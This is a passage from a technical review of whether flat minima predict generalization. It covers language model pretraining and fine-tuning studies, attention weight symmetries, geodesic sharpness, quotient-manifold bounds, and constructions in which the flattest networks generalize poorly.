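Both measures rank the six kinds of training in exactly the wrong order. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other architectures on CIFAR data, where the unregularized networks were the flattest and generalized worst. But among unregularized networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps. So these measures also predict generalization within a group of similarly trained networks but not across groups.

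They suggest that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned, and that a good solution to a hard task may need to be sharp. Differences in confidence could explain much of the table more simply. Both measures fall as a network becomes more confident on its training set, and the augmented networks had not fitted the original images as completely as the others. SAM may also leave a network less confident, even at 100% training accuracy. Comparing networks at equal training loss would help separate these explanations.

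Attention symmetries cannot explain the results for vision transformers, at least if the measures are computed exactly. These symmetries act linearly on the weights, and no linear symmetry changes the Fisher–Rao norm. Relative flatness uses only the last layer, and the symmetries don't change the features that reach it.

TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, was an exception to the overall pattern. SAM alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm of ResNet-18 from 0.48 to 0.43 and raised its test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

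### Language models with equal pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict words in so much text that its loss on new text is close to its training loss. This leaves little generalization gap to explain, so researchers instead ask whether flatness predicts downstream performance, which is how well the model does after it is adapted to another task.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied models with almost identical pretraining loss. They generated artificial text from known probability distributions, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach, and trained models until the models' loss was close to that minimum. They compared the Hessian trace of the pretraining loss with accuracy on classification tasks.

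One experiment compared a transformer with 235 million weights, trained normally, with another trained with an added objective designed to spoil its downstream performance. Both had a pretraining loss of 3.20. The normal model had a Hessian trace of 8.0 and a downstream accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Continuing to train after the loss had levelled off also lowered the trace, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another.

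Larger models also had flatter minima and higher accuracy. On one dataset, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as model size increased, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues compared the models on a single loss surface by treating each small transformer as a particular setting of the weights in a larger one.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that stochastic gradient descent moves toward flatter solutions once it reaches the lowest loss. Text is never fully predictable, so individual examples still produce gradients at the minimum. The covariance of these gradients equals the Hessian at that point, and the resulting noise gradually moves the weights along the set of minima toward solutions where the Hessian has a lower trace.

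This result is some of the best evidence for flatness in language models because the loss is held almost constant. It also shows a limit of measures that depend only on a network's function. If two models assign the same probabilities to every word, such a measure has the same value for both, although the features of one may be more useful for another task. But the Hessian trace is not invariant to rescaling, and the methods used to produce the different models may have changed both their features and the scale of their weights.

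Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar relationship with real text. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under seven learning-rate schedules, one of which kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. The constant schedule gave a higher pretraining loss but the best average benchmark score after fine-tuning, by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger.

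In the 1-billion-weight models, schedules that lowered the learning rate ended with a Hessian trace about two to three times as high as those that didn't. The Pearson correlation between the trace and the fine-tuned score was −0.709, so flatter models tended to score higher. With only seven schedules, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The models also had different pretraining losses, so this comparison is less controlled than Liu and colleagues' comparison. The trace again depends on how the weights are scaled.

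### Forgetting after pretraining

A flat minimum might help a pretrained model in a more direct way, by protecting what it already knows when the weights change. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$ and the gradient of the pretraining loss is small, this rise is about

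$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. Forgetting then depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves in that direction.

The lack of invariance matters less here because fine-tuning changes the actual weights, and rescaled copies of a model can respond differently to the same change. In the two-weight example, the extra sharpness at $(10,\,0.1)$ doesn't affect test error, but it does mean that the same change in $b$ raises the loss more there than at $(1,1)$.

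The researchers trained language models with 20 million to 150 million weights and fine-tuned them on five datasets. Pretraining with SAM reduced forgetting compared with the standard optimizer, AdamW. When a 60-million-weight model was fine-tuned on code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM still had an advantage between models with equal pretraining loss, so its benefit was not only the effect of a shorter training run. Higher learning rates and a shorter final learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting, though they sometimes raised the pretraining loss.

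They then applied SAM during a late stage of training OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model's benchmark average was slightly lower than that of the same model trained with the standard method (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset, it had lost 31% less performance than the standard version. It also lost 40% less when the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

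Models trained with SAM or with higher learning rates had lower curvature along the direction of fine-tuning, which fits the proposed mechanism. But the quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, particularly after long pretraining or large fine-tuning steps. Watts and colleagues also point out that the direction of fine-tuning depends on the pretrained model, so this curvature is not a property of the pretrained model alone.

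It is less clear whether learning-rate decay itself causes the sharpness in large models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a direct test on SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, that compared a constant learning rate with one lowered to zero. The test was inconclusive because it lasted only 2,000 steps and used different data from the original training.

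### Predicting the quality of fine-tuned language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune language models. It freezes the original weights and trains an added matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) noted that hardly anyone had studied the correlation between sharpness and generalization for LoRA.

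O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this in 224 fine-tuning runs on two models with about 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used LoRA and full fine-tuning on four business tasks, and varied the learning rate and batch size. They measured sharpness with the trace of the Fisher information matrix, as an estimate of the Hessian trace.

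Loss on held-out examples predicted the task score, with Spearman correlations from −0.38 to −0.88 across the four combinations of model and fine-tuning method. The Fisher trace correlated more weakly with the score in every combination, and for full fine-tuning of Llama the correlation had the wrong sign.

The evidence for flatness was slightly stronger among pairs of runs with almost equal loss. The flatter run had the higher task score in 57% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the combination. The highest figure comes from 17 of 22 pairs, and because one run can appear in several pairs, it is less certain than it would be with 22 independent pairs.

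The trace was more useful for predicting whether a model kept its general abilities. O'Neill and colleagues compared eight models, fine-tuned with either AdamW or the newer optimizer Muon, on a general instruction-following test. The Fisher trace had a Spearman correlation of −0.71 with the score, compared with −0.36 for the loss. Muon's models were flatter and scored higher on all four datasets. In a separate experiment that varied the number of epochs, flatter models again did somewhat better on the general test at equal loss, but sharper ones did better on the task they were trained for.

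These results do not settle whether an invariant measure would predict test error, because the Fisher trace changes under rescaling. As in the two-weight example, multiplying one of LoRA's two thin matrices by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the model unchanged but alters the trace. Each trace estimate also used only 64 random samples, so noise could have hidden a modest correlation.

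## Do the symmetries of attention explain the weak correlation in transformers?

Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by rescaling the weights, but attention layers allow many other weight changes that leave the network's function the same. Da Silva and colleagues argue that this is why adaptive sharpness correlated so weakly with generalization in transformers. They propose a measure called geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent settings of the attention weights as a single point.

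### What attention leaves undetermined

A transformer represents each word or image patch, called a token, by a vector of $d$ numbers. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. An attention head, which passes information between tokens, has four weight matrices with $d$ rows and $h$ columns each: the query matrix $Q$, the key matrix $K$, the value matrix $V$ and the output matrix $O$. Leaving out biases, it computes

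$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQK^\top X^\top}{\sqrt h}\right)XVO^\top .$$

The query and key matrices appear only in the product $QK^\top$, so they have the matrix symmetry described earlier. Replacing $Q$ by $QA^{-1}$ and $K$ by $KA^\top$, for any invertible $h\times h$ matrix $A$, does not change what the head computes. The same holds for $V$ and $O$, with a separate choice of $A$.

For example, let $Q$ and $K$ both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared entries of $QK^\top-I$. Taking $A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ gives the equivalent pair

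$$QA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad KA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Scaling individual weights cannot turn one pair into the other, because a zero stays zero when multiplied. The adjusted trace from adaptive sharpness is 4 for the original pair and 40 for the new one.

In the models that da Silva and colleagues tested, $h$ is 64, so each $A$ has 4,096 entries. Scaling individual weights accounts for only the 64 on the diagonal. Still, these symmetries make a fairly small share of the attention weights redundant. The share is $h/2d$, or about 4% in these models, where each token is represented by $d=768$ numbers. It reaches one half only for a single head with $h=d$. But even a small share can matter a lot, since one redundant direction was enough to make sharpness arbitrary in the two-weight network.

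Symmetries can hide other features of the loss surface. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that independently trained models can appear to lie in separate basins even when a path of low loss connects them, often because symmetries make equivalent models look different.

### Treating equivalent networks as one point

The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings we can reach from it by applying the symmetry. In the two-weight example with positive weights, the orbits are the curves on which $ab$ is constant. The quotient manifold is the space we get by treating each orbit as one point. Here it is a half-line, because the positive number $c=ab$ identifies each orbit.

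To measure sharpness on this half-line, we need distances between orbits. Ordinary distance doesn't work because it depends on where we start on the orbit. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both lie on the curve $ab=1$. The nearest point to $(1,1)$ on the curve $ab=1.21$ is $(1.1,\,1.1)$, at a distance of 0.141, but the same curve is only 0.021 away from $(10,\,0.1)$.

The solution is a Riemannian metric that gives a step the same length before and after a symmetry moves both the weights and the step. The metric with entries $1/a^2$ and $1/b^2$ does this for rescaling, and it makes both distances 0.135.

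At each point, the vertical directions lead along the orbit and do not change the network. The horizontal directions are at right angles to them, as measured by the metric. At $(a,b)$ the vertical direction is $(a,-b)$, which raises one weight and lowers the other by the same percentage. The horizontal direction is $(a,b)$, which raises both by the same percentage. A horizontal step goes straight across to neighboring orbits, so it can represent a step on the quotient manifold.

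This construction fails at some exceptional weights. For example, the orbit of $(0,0)$ is a single point instead of a curve, so we leave it out. For attention, the columns of each matrix must be linearly independent. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that the construction works for generic transformer weights. But the paper uses the ordinary Euclidean metric to define the horizontal directions, and that metric changes along the orbits unless $A$ is a rotation or reflection. The Euclidean metric therefore cannot give every copy the same sharpness.

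For shallow networks, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) combines rescaling with the reordering of hidden units. Reordering adds separate copies to an orbit but no new directions along it.

### The first quotient measure

Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*, built a quotient manifold for rescaling whole layers. Their metric divides the squared length of each layer's change by the squared norm of that layer's weights:

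$$\|\xi\|^2=\sum_{l}\frac{\|\xi_l\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2}.$$

Multiplying a layer by 10 also multiplies the matching change in its weights by 10, so the factor cancels. They measure sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss per unit of squared length. In the two-weight example, this sharpness is 2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$.

They compute it with a version of the power method. They start from a random direction, multiply it by the Hessian, multiply each layer's part of the result by $\|W_l\|^2$, rescale the whole vector to length 1, and repeat until the direction converges. To check the invariance, they multiplied the three layers of a small network by 100, 30 and 1/3,000, and the measure changed by less than one part in a million.

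They then repeated the comparison of small and large batches, with five runs for each network. The small batches had 256 examples, and the large ones had 5,000 on MNIST and 2,000 on CIFAR-10.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.6% | 96.8% | 0.096 | 73,805 |
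| LeNet, MNIST | 98.4% | 97.8% | 0.00006 | 4.03 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 71.5% | 1,790 | 28,533 |
| VGG16 type, CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 68.6% | 69 | 25,395 |

Large-batch minima were sharper in all four cases, so differences in layer scale cannot explain the pattern Keskar and colleagues found. Rangamani and colleagues describe the increase in sharpness as three to four orders of magnitude, but it ranges from 16-fold to about 770,000-fold, with no clear relation to the loss of accuracy. The AlexNet-type network lost 1.7 points with a 16-fold increase, and LeNet lost 0.6 points with a 67,000-fold increase. The large-batch runs also used ten times the learning rate. Every network fitted its training set perfectly, with a loss of around 0.0001, so modest differences in confidence could have changed the curvature a great deal.

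To account for the rescaling of single units, they suggested dividing each weight's squared change by the square of that weight. Adaptive sharpness is based on the same metric, though Kwon and colleagues, who proposed it two years later, did not describe it geometrically.

### How geodesic sharpness works

da Silva and colleagues extend the quotient approach to attention. They start with a metric that the matrix $A$ cannot change. For a change $\xi=(\xi_Q,\xi_K)$ in the query and key matrices, one of their two choices is

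$$\|\xi\|^2_{\rm rel}=\operatorname{tr}\!\big[(Q^\top Q)^{-1}\xi_Q^\top\xi_Q\big]+\operatorname{tr}\!\big[(K^\top K)^{-1}\xi_K^\top\xi_K\big].$$

This metric measures changes relative to the size of the matrices, so we call it the relative metric. When $A$ acts on $Q$ and $\xi_Q$ together, it multiplies $(Q^\top Q)^{-1}$ and $\xi_Q^\top\xi_Q$ by factors that cancel inside the trace. With the relative metric, the trace of the curvature is 8 for both pairs of 2-by-2 matrices, whereas the adjusted trace was 4 for one pair and 40 for the other.

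The other choice, the mixed metric, measures how far each change would move the product:

$$\|\xi\|^2_{\rm mix}=\|\xi_QK^\top\|^2+\|Q\,\xi_K^\top\|^2 .$$

The next ingredient is the path. A straight line in the weights is generally not the shortest path once the metric varies from point to point. The curves that replace straight lines are called geodesics. Let $\gamma_\xi$ be the geodesic that starts at the trained weights $w$ with velocity $\xi$. Geodesic sharpness is the largest loss increase at the end of any such path of length at most $\rho$, using only horizontal starting directions:

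$$S_{\rm geo}(w,\rho)=\max_{\|\xi\|\le\rho}L\big(\gamma_\xi(1)\big)-L(w).$$

The two-weight example shows how much the path affects the loss. Both weights start at 1 and increase at an initial rate of 10%. A straight line ends at $(1.1,\,1.1)$, where $ab=1.21$ and the loss is 0.0221. With the relative metric, the weights grow exponentially to $e^{0.1}$, so $ab$ is 1.221 and the loss is 0.0245. With the mixed metric, they grow to $\sqrt{1.2}$, so $ab$ is 1.2 and the loss is 0.0200. The differences shrink quickly as the step gets shorter.

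For attention, da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics, so they use the approximation

$$\gamma_\xi(1)\approx w+\xi-\tfrac12\Gamma(\xi,\xi).$$

The correction $\Gamma$ comes from the derivatives of the metric and bends the path. If we drop it, the path ends at $w+\xi$. If we also use the metric with entries $1/w_i^2$, the limit on the length becomes $\|\xi/|w|\,\|_2\le\rho$, which gives exactly the definition of adaptive sharpness with $p=2$. (Strictly, adaptive sharpness also allows vertical directions, but at a minimum these don't change the loss to second order.)

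Dropping $\Gamma$ makes the paths straight, but it does not reintroduce the attention problem as long as the metric is still invariant under $A$. The symmetry acts linearly on the weights, so it maps straight lines to straight lines, and it preserves their lengths under this metric. The same losses can therefore be reached within a given distance.

### Computing it

The search for the worst perturbation uses Auto-PGD, as Andriushchenko and colleagues' search does, with a few changes. Each round goes as follows:

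- Move the weights to $w+\xi-\tfrac12\Gamma(\xi,\xi)$ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
- Convert the gradient with the inverse of the metric. For the relative metric, this means multiplying the query part by $Q^\top Q$ and the key part by $K^\top K$.
- Take a step uphill, remove the vertical part of $\xi$, and shorten $\xi$ if it is longer than $\rho$.

For the relative metric, removing the vertical part means solving a matrix equation, which takes computation that grows as $h^3$. With $h=64$ this takes little compute, and the mixed metric has an explicit formula. The procedure needs no second derivatives of the loss, and da Silva and colleagues expect running the network and computing its gradients to take most of the time, as with adaptive sharpness. The procedure treats weights outside the attention layers as adaptive sharpness does.

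The relative metric is numerically unstable when $Q^\top Q$ is nearly singular, because the inverse then has huge entries. To prevent this, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $Q^\top Q$ before inverting it, which makes the invariance only approximate, as damping did for the Fisher matrix. They tried four multiples, including zero, and the correlation on the BERT models described below was between 0.21 and 0.28.

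### Stronger correlations, in both directions

da Silva and colleagues tested three sets of models. The table gives Kendall correlations with the generalization gap, so the wide-minimum hypothesis predicts positive numbers.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
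| 35 BERT models, fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness had the stronger correlation in every row, but only the BERT results matched the hypothesis. Among the CLIP models, the sharper of two models had the *smaller* generalization gap in about 85% of pairs. If symmetries had merely been hiding the benefit of flatness, removing them should have moved this correlation from −0.41 towards positive values, but it became more negative.

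The negative sign is easiest to understand in the diagonal networks. These have two weight vectors $u$ and $v$ and predict $\sum_i x_iu_iv_i$, so the products $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ act as the coefficients of a linear model. The true model had 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero, and the networks trained until their loss reached $10^{-5}$.

Suppose there are two coefficients and one training example, with inputs $(1,1)$ and target 1. Both $\beta=(1,0)$ and $\beta=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ fit it perfectly. With the relative metric, geodesic sharpness is proportional to $\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2$ when $\rho$ is small, so the first solution is twice as sharp as the second. If the true coefficients are $(1,0)$, the sharper solution is correct. A sparse truth requires large coefficients on a few inputs, which make a minimum sharp by this measure. This probably explains much of the −0.83. With a dense truth such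 as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the flatter solution would be correct.

The −0.86 for the mixed metric is more puzzling. That metric measures changes in the coefficients themselves, and the loss is a quadratic function of the coefficients with the same curvature everywhere, so for a small enough radius, every perfect fit without zero coefficients should get the same sharpness. The variation in the experiment must come from something else, perhaps the remaining training loss or limits on how far very small coefficients can move.

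The result for the CLIP models may have a different explanation. Fine-tuning that fits the training images more closely tends to widen the gap between training and test error, and also makes a model more confident. Confidence makes a minimum look flatter, and geodesic sharpness doesn't correct for this, so the models with the largest gaps could look flattest even if width had no influence on generalization. Correlations among models with equal training loss would test this, but da Silva and colleagues don't report any.

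They acknowledge that the changing sign limits the measure's use as a predictor, and suggest that one must also consider the data. For now, someone with a new set of transformers would know that geodesic sharpness may correlate with the generalization gap, but not whether to pick the flattest or the sharpest model.

### Is it really the attention symmetry?

Andriushchenko and colleagues found weak correlations with test error, between −0.08 and 0.20 for worst-case adaptive sharpness on the same 72 CLIP models. The correlations in the table are with the generalization gap. The −0.41 also uses adaptive sharpness, so the symmetries of attention don't explain why it is stronger. Some of this is probably due to using the gap instead of test error, and to differences in the norm and the radius.

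An experiment on the BERT models tests the bent paths and the new way of measuring lengths separately. Without the bent paths, the correlation $\tau$ fell from 0.28 to 0.22 for the relative metric and from 0.38 to 0.24 for the mixed one. With the bent paths but the old lengths, it fell to −0.15 and 0.01. The new lengths therefore matter more, which fits the symmetry explanation. But the experiment used only 35 models, and with that many, $\tau$ has a standard deviation of about 0.12 even when the two orderings are unrelated. The models' generalization gaps also differed by only about half a percentage point.

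Another reason to doubt this explanation is that symmetries can distort a comparison only if the models lie at different points along their orbits, and these models may not. The CLIP models all started from one pretrained model, and the BERT models all started from another. With very small steps, gradient descent preserves $Q^\top Q-K^\top K$, just as it preserves $a^2-b^2$ in the two-weight network. Fine-tuned models should therefore stay at similar points along their orbits, although larger steps, weight decay and Adam-type optimizers weaken this argument. The new metric may help mainly because it allows a more informative set of perturbations.

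One could test this by choosing $A$ for each model so that $Q^\top Q=K^\top K$, and then computing ordinary adaptive sharpness. If differences along the orbits were causing the weak correlation, this alone should strengthen it. Transformers trained from different random starting weights would be an even better test.

The choice of metric also remains open. da Silva and colleagues compare it to choosing a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales an optimizer's steps, and find similar results with the two metrics they try. But the two can disagree when we compare different functions. If we change the target in the two-weight example from 1 to 3, the minimum becomes nine times as sharp under the relative metric but stays equally sharp under the mixed metric. Both metrics are fully invariant, so we can't use invariance to choose between them. The radius could also matter, since changing it changed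 even the sign of the correlation for adaptive sharpness, but da Silva and colleagues report a single correlation for each metric and set of models.

Other evidence suggests that symmetries don't fully explain the weak correlation. Attention symmetries don't affect relative flatness in the last layer or the Fisher–Rao norm, yet Mason-Williams and colleagues found that both measures often ranked vision transformers in the wrong order. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that classical sharpness did not reliably predict generalization in GPT-2, a language model. Among models trained with AdamW, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, the same sign as in the CLIP models. A measure based on training dynamics did better.

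Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, report strong and consistent correlations with a measure that removes far less symmetry. They take the Hessian eigenvalues of one layer, divide them by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and compute

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

for a chosen $\alpha$. This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Rescaling the layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels, but rescaling single units or inserting a matrix $A$ generally changes the result. If these correlations hold up in transformers, a useful predictor doesn't need to be invariant under $A$. It would not be a measure of width, though. For $\alpha=2$, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give −0.02, while 60 and 60 give −0.69, which counts as flatter. Multiplying both 60s by a million would still give −0.69.

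### A theorem for flatness on the quotient

None of these experiments explains why flatness on a quotient manifold should help. Miyagawa proved a conditional link. The theory covers networks with a single output and squared error that fit their $m$ training examples exactly. It defines quotient flatness, $F$, as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient manifold, so a high $F$ means a sharp minimum. For an exact fit,

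$$F=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2,$$

where the gradient describes how the output on example $i$ changes as one moves across the orbits, and the quotient metric measures its length.

Miyagawa then uses the first layer to move from weights to inputs, as Chen and colleagues do in their bound on compression. He shows that the average squared slope of the network with respect to its input is at most $CF$, where $C$ depends on the size of the first layer, the length of the shortest training input, and how the quotient metric compares with ordinary distances in the first layer.

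To reach new data, the theorem assumes that all but a share $\delta$ of it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some training example, and that no training example accounts for more than $\nu/m$ of the total. It also assumes that the network is exactly linear within distance $\varepsilon$ of each training example, that the true function has slope at most $S$, and that both functions stay between $-M$ and $M$. The expected squared error on new data is then at most

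$$2\nu\varepsilon^2\,(CF+S^2)+4M^2\delta .$$

A network with a small slope stays close to the correct value between a training example and a nearby new one. The weak point is the covering assumption, which Miyagawa notes is plausible for tightly clustered data but restrictive when high-dimensional data is spread out, as large collections of photographs may well be. Since $C$ varies between networks, the network with the lower $F$ does not necessarily have the better guarantee.

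Another theorem gives $F\le 2b/s$ if stochastic gradient descent with batch size $b$ and learning rate $s$ is stable near the solution, meaning that one step does not increase the expected squared distance from it. Small batches and high learning rates therefore permit only flat solutions.

This applies to gradient descent on the quotient manifold, which is not how engineers train networks. An ordinary gradient step changes $ab$ about 50 times as much at $(10,\,0.1)$ as at $(1,1)$, so its effect on the network depends on where along the orbit it is taken. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which takes up the argument about attention symmetries, has a theorem for transformers with the same difficulty, because the theorem assumes that the average step and the noise are the same for every copy of a network.

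Miyagawa's experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples, generated by another small network. Of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 were stable, and all 11 satisfied $F\le 2b/s$. A separate test used 32 networks, with four random seeds for each of eight widths. The 28 networks that fitted the data all had errors below the bound. The new data came from small balls around the training points, so the covering assumption held by design.

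These tests confirm the inequalities but show little about how useful they are. With batches of 25, a learning rate of 0.1 and the typical constants from the experiment, the stability theorem only guarantees that $F$ is at most 500. The error bound is then about 135, although the squared error could never exceed 0.96. Miyagawa leaves cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, for future work because it adds a term that breaks the formula for $F$.

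## Does lower sharpness cause better generalization, and does the answer depend on the data?

Miyagawa's theorem guarantees a low error only when new data lies close to the training data. The data can also determine which of two invariant measures picks the better network. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve by hand.

### Two invariant measures with opposite rankings

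A diagonal linear network acts as a linear model whose coefficients are the products $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ of its weights. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, and suppose that the input features are uncorrelated over the training set and that each has a sum of squares of 1. At the lowest loss, the Hessian splits into one block for each coefficient:

$$H_i=\begin{pmatrix}v_i^2&u_iv_i\\u_iv_i&u_i^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

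This is the Hessian of the two-weight example, and its trace again changes under rescaling. To prevent this, Andriushchenko and colleagues let $u_i$ change in proportion to $\sqrt{|u_i|/|v_i|}$ and $v_i$ in proportion to $\sqrt{|v_i|/|u_i|}$. If we multiply $u_i$ by 10 and divide $v_i$ by 10, the permitted changes grow and shrink by the same factors. Multiplying each row and column of the block by its scale gives

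$$\tilde H_i=\begin{pmatrix}|\beta_i|&\beta_i\\\beta_i&|\beta_i|\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $2|\beta_i|$. The small-radius formulas for adaptive sharpness then become

$$S_{\rm avg}\approx\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\tilde H=\rho^2\sum_i|\beta_i|,\qquad S_{\max}\approx\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(\tilde H)=\rho^2\max_i|\beta_i| .$$

These are also the ordinary sharpness values of the balanced copy of the network, in which $|u_i|=|v_i|$ for every $i$. If we scale each weight's change by the size of that weight, as Kwon and colleagues do, the same calculation gives the squares of the coefficients instead. The table leaves out the factor $\rho^2$.

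| Measure | $\beta=(3,0,0,0)$ | $\beta=(1,1,1,1)$ | Flatter solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, balanced scales | 3 | 4 | $(3,0,0,0)$ |
| Worst case, balanced scales | 3 | 1 | $(1,1,1,1)$ |
| Average, scaled by weight size | 9 | 4 | $(1,1,1,1)$ |
| Worst case, scaled by weight size | 9 | 1 | $(1,1,1,1)$ |

All four measures are invariant to rescaling. Only the measure in the top row favors the right solution when the true function is sparse (it depends on only a few inputs), while the other three favor it when the function is dense (it depends about equally on every input).

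The derivation has a gap because only one $\beta$ can fit the data when the features are uncorrelated, as it assumes, so there are no solutions to compare. But the two measures also disagree without this assumption. Suppose the first feature has a correlation of 2/3 with each of the other three, and those three have a correlation of 1/6 with one another. Three training examples can produce these correlations, and both solutions then make the same predictions on all three. The average measure with balanced scales is still 3 against 4, and the worst-case measure is 3 against 2.33.

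Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks, with different learning rates and starting weights, on a sparse task like da Silva and colleagues'. The adjusted trace with balanced scales closely matched the sum of absolute coefficients and had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, better than the ordinary trace. The adjusted largest eigenvalue could rank the networks in the opposite order. The negative correlation da Silva and colleagues found came from standard adaptive sharpness, which depends on the squared coefficients. Andriushchenko and colleagues could choose the right measure because they knew the true solution was sparse, but nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs or text.

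### When the flattest networks fail

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) accept that some sharp networks generalize well and ask whether the flattest networks always do.

Their inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They use two-layer ReLU networks with squared error, and measure sharpness by the Hessian trace. For a network that fits all $m$ examples exactly,

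$$\operatorname{tr}H=\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2 .$$

Suppose the hidden units have biases and only one unit, with output $h$ and outgoing weight $c$, is active on an example, so that $|ch|=1$. The squared gradient is $c^2(d+1)+h^2$, which is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$. Wen and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any number of active units. With $d=30$, the trace therefore cannot go below $4\sqrt{31}\approx22.3$.

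Two very different networks reach this limit. One has four active units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, and is always right. The other memorizes the training data with one unit per example, and each unit responds only to its own example. On any other input this network outputs zero, which counts as an error. With 100 training examples, it is right on fewer than one in ten million of the possible inputs.

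Invariance doesn't solve this problem. The limit of 22.3 holds for all weights, including every rescaled copy, so taking the flattest copy gives both networks the same value. Scaling the trace by weight size does distinguish them, but not reliably. The adjusted trace is 8 for the network with four active units. For a memorizing network, it depends on how narrowly the units respond, and is 409 if each unit responds to only one of the billion possible inputs. If each unit is just narrow enough to ignore the nearest other training example, and that example shares 22 of its 30 inputs, the adjusted trace is about 3.8. By this measure, this second memorizing network is flatter than the network that is always right, even though it outputs zero on roughly three quarters of all inputs.

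Removing the biases changes the answer. A unit without a bias responds to about half of all inputs, so it can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest networks then have an error of at most $d/m$, up to logarithmic factors. They also tested whether SAM, using one example at a time, finds solutions that generalize. The tests used $d=30$, 100 training examples and normalization layers that do not subtract the mean.

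| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and batch normalization | Yes, if the training set is varied enough | Yes |
| Biases and layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalization, SAM generalized almost perfectly even though equally flat memorizing solutions exist, so something other than low sharpness must have led it to a solution that generalizes. Wen and colleagues do not identify what that was, and they tested only shallow networks on artificial data.

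*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect such failures. It proves that flatness implies generalization in two-layer ReLU networks, but the amount of data required grows exponentially with the input dimension. The hard cases are networks whose units have large weights and are rarely active, much like the memorizing network.

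Flatness can fail to predict generalization in even simpler problems. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) study convex losses, which have no separate valleys. They call a minimum flat only if the training loss is zero throughout a ball around it. They construct problems in which a flat minimum has a large error on new data and a sharp one generalizes perfectly. An exact version of SAM can converge to a flat minimum that generalizes badly, and the usual approximate version can end at a sharp one that also generalizes badly. Ordinary gradient descent generalizes well in the same setting. These are worst-case constructions, so they don't show how often this happens in real problems.

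### How sharpness-aware minimization works

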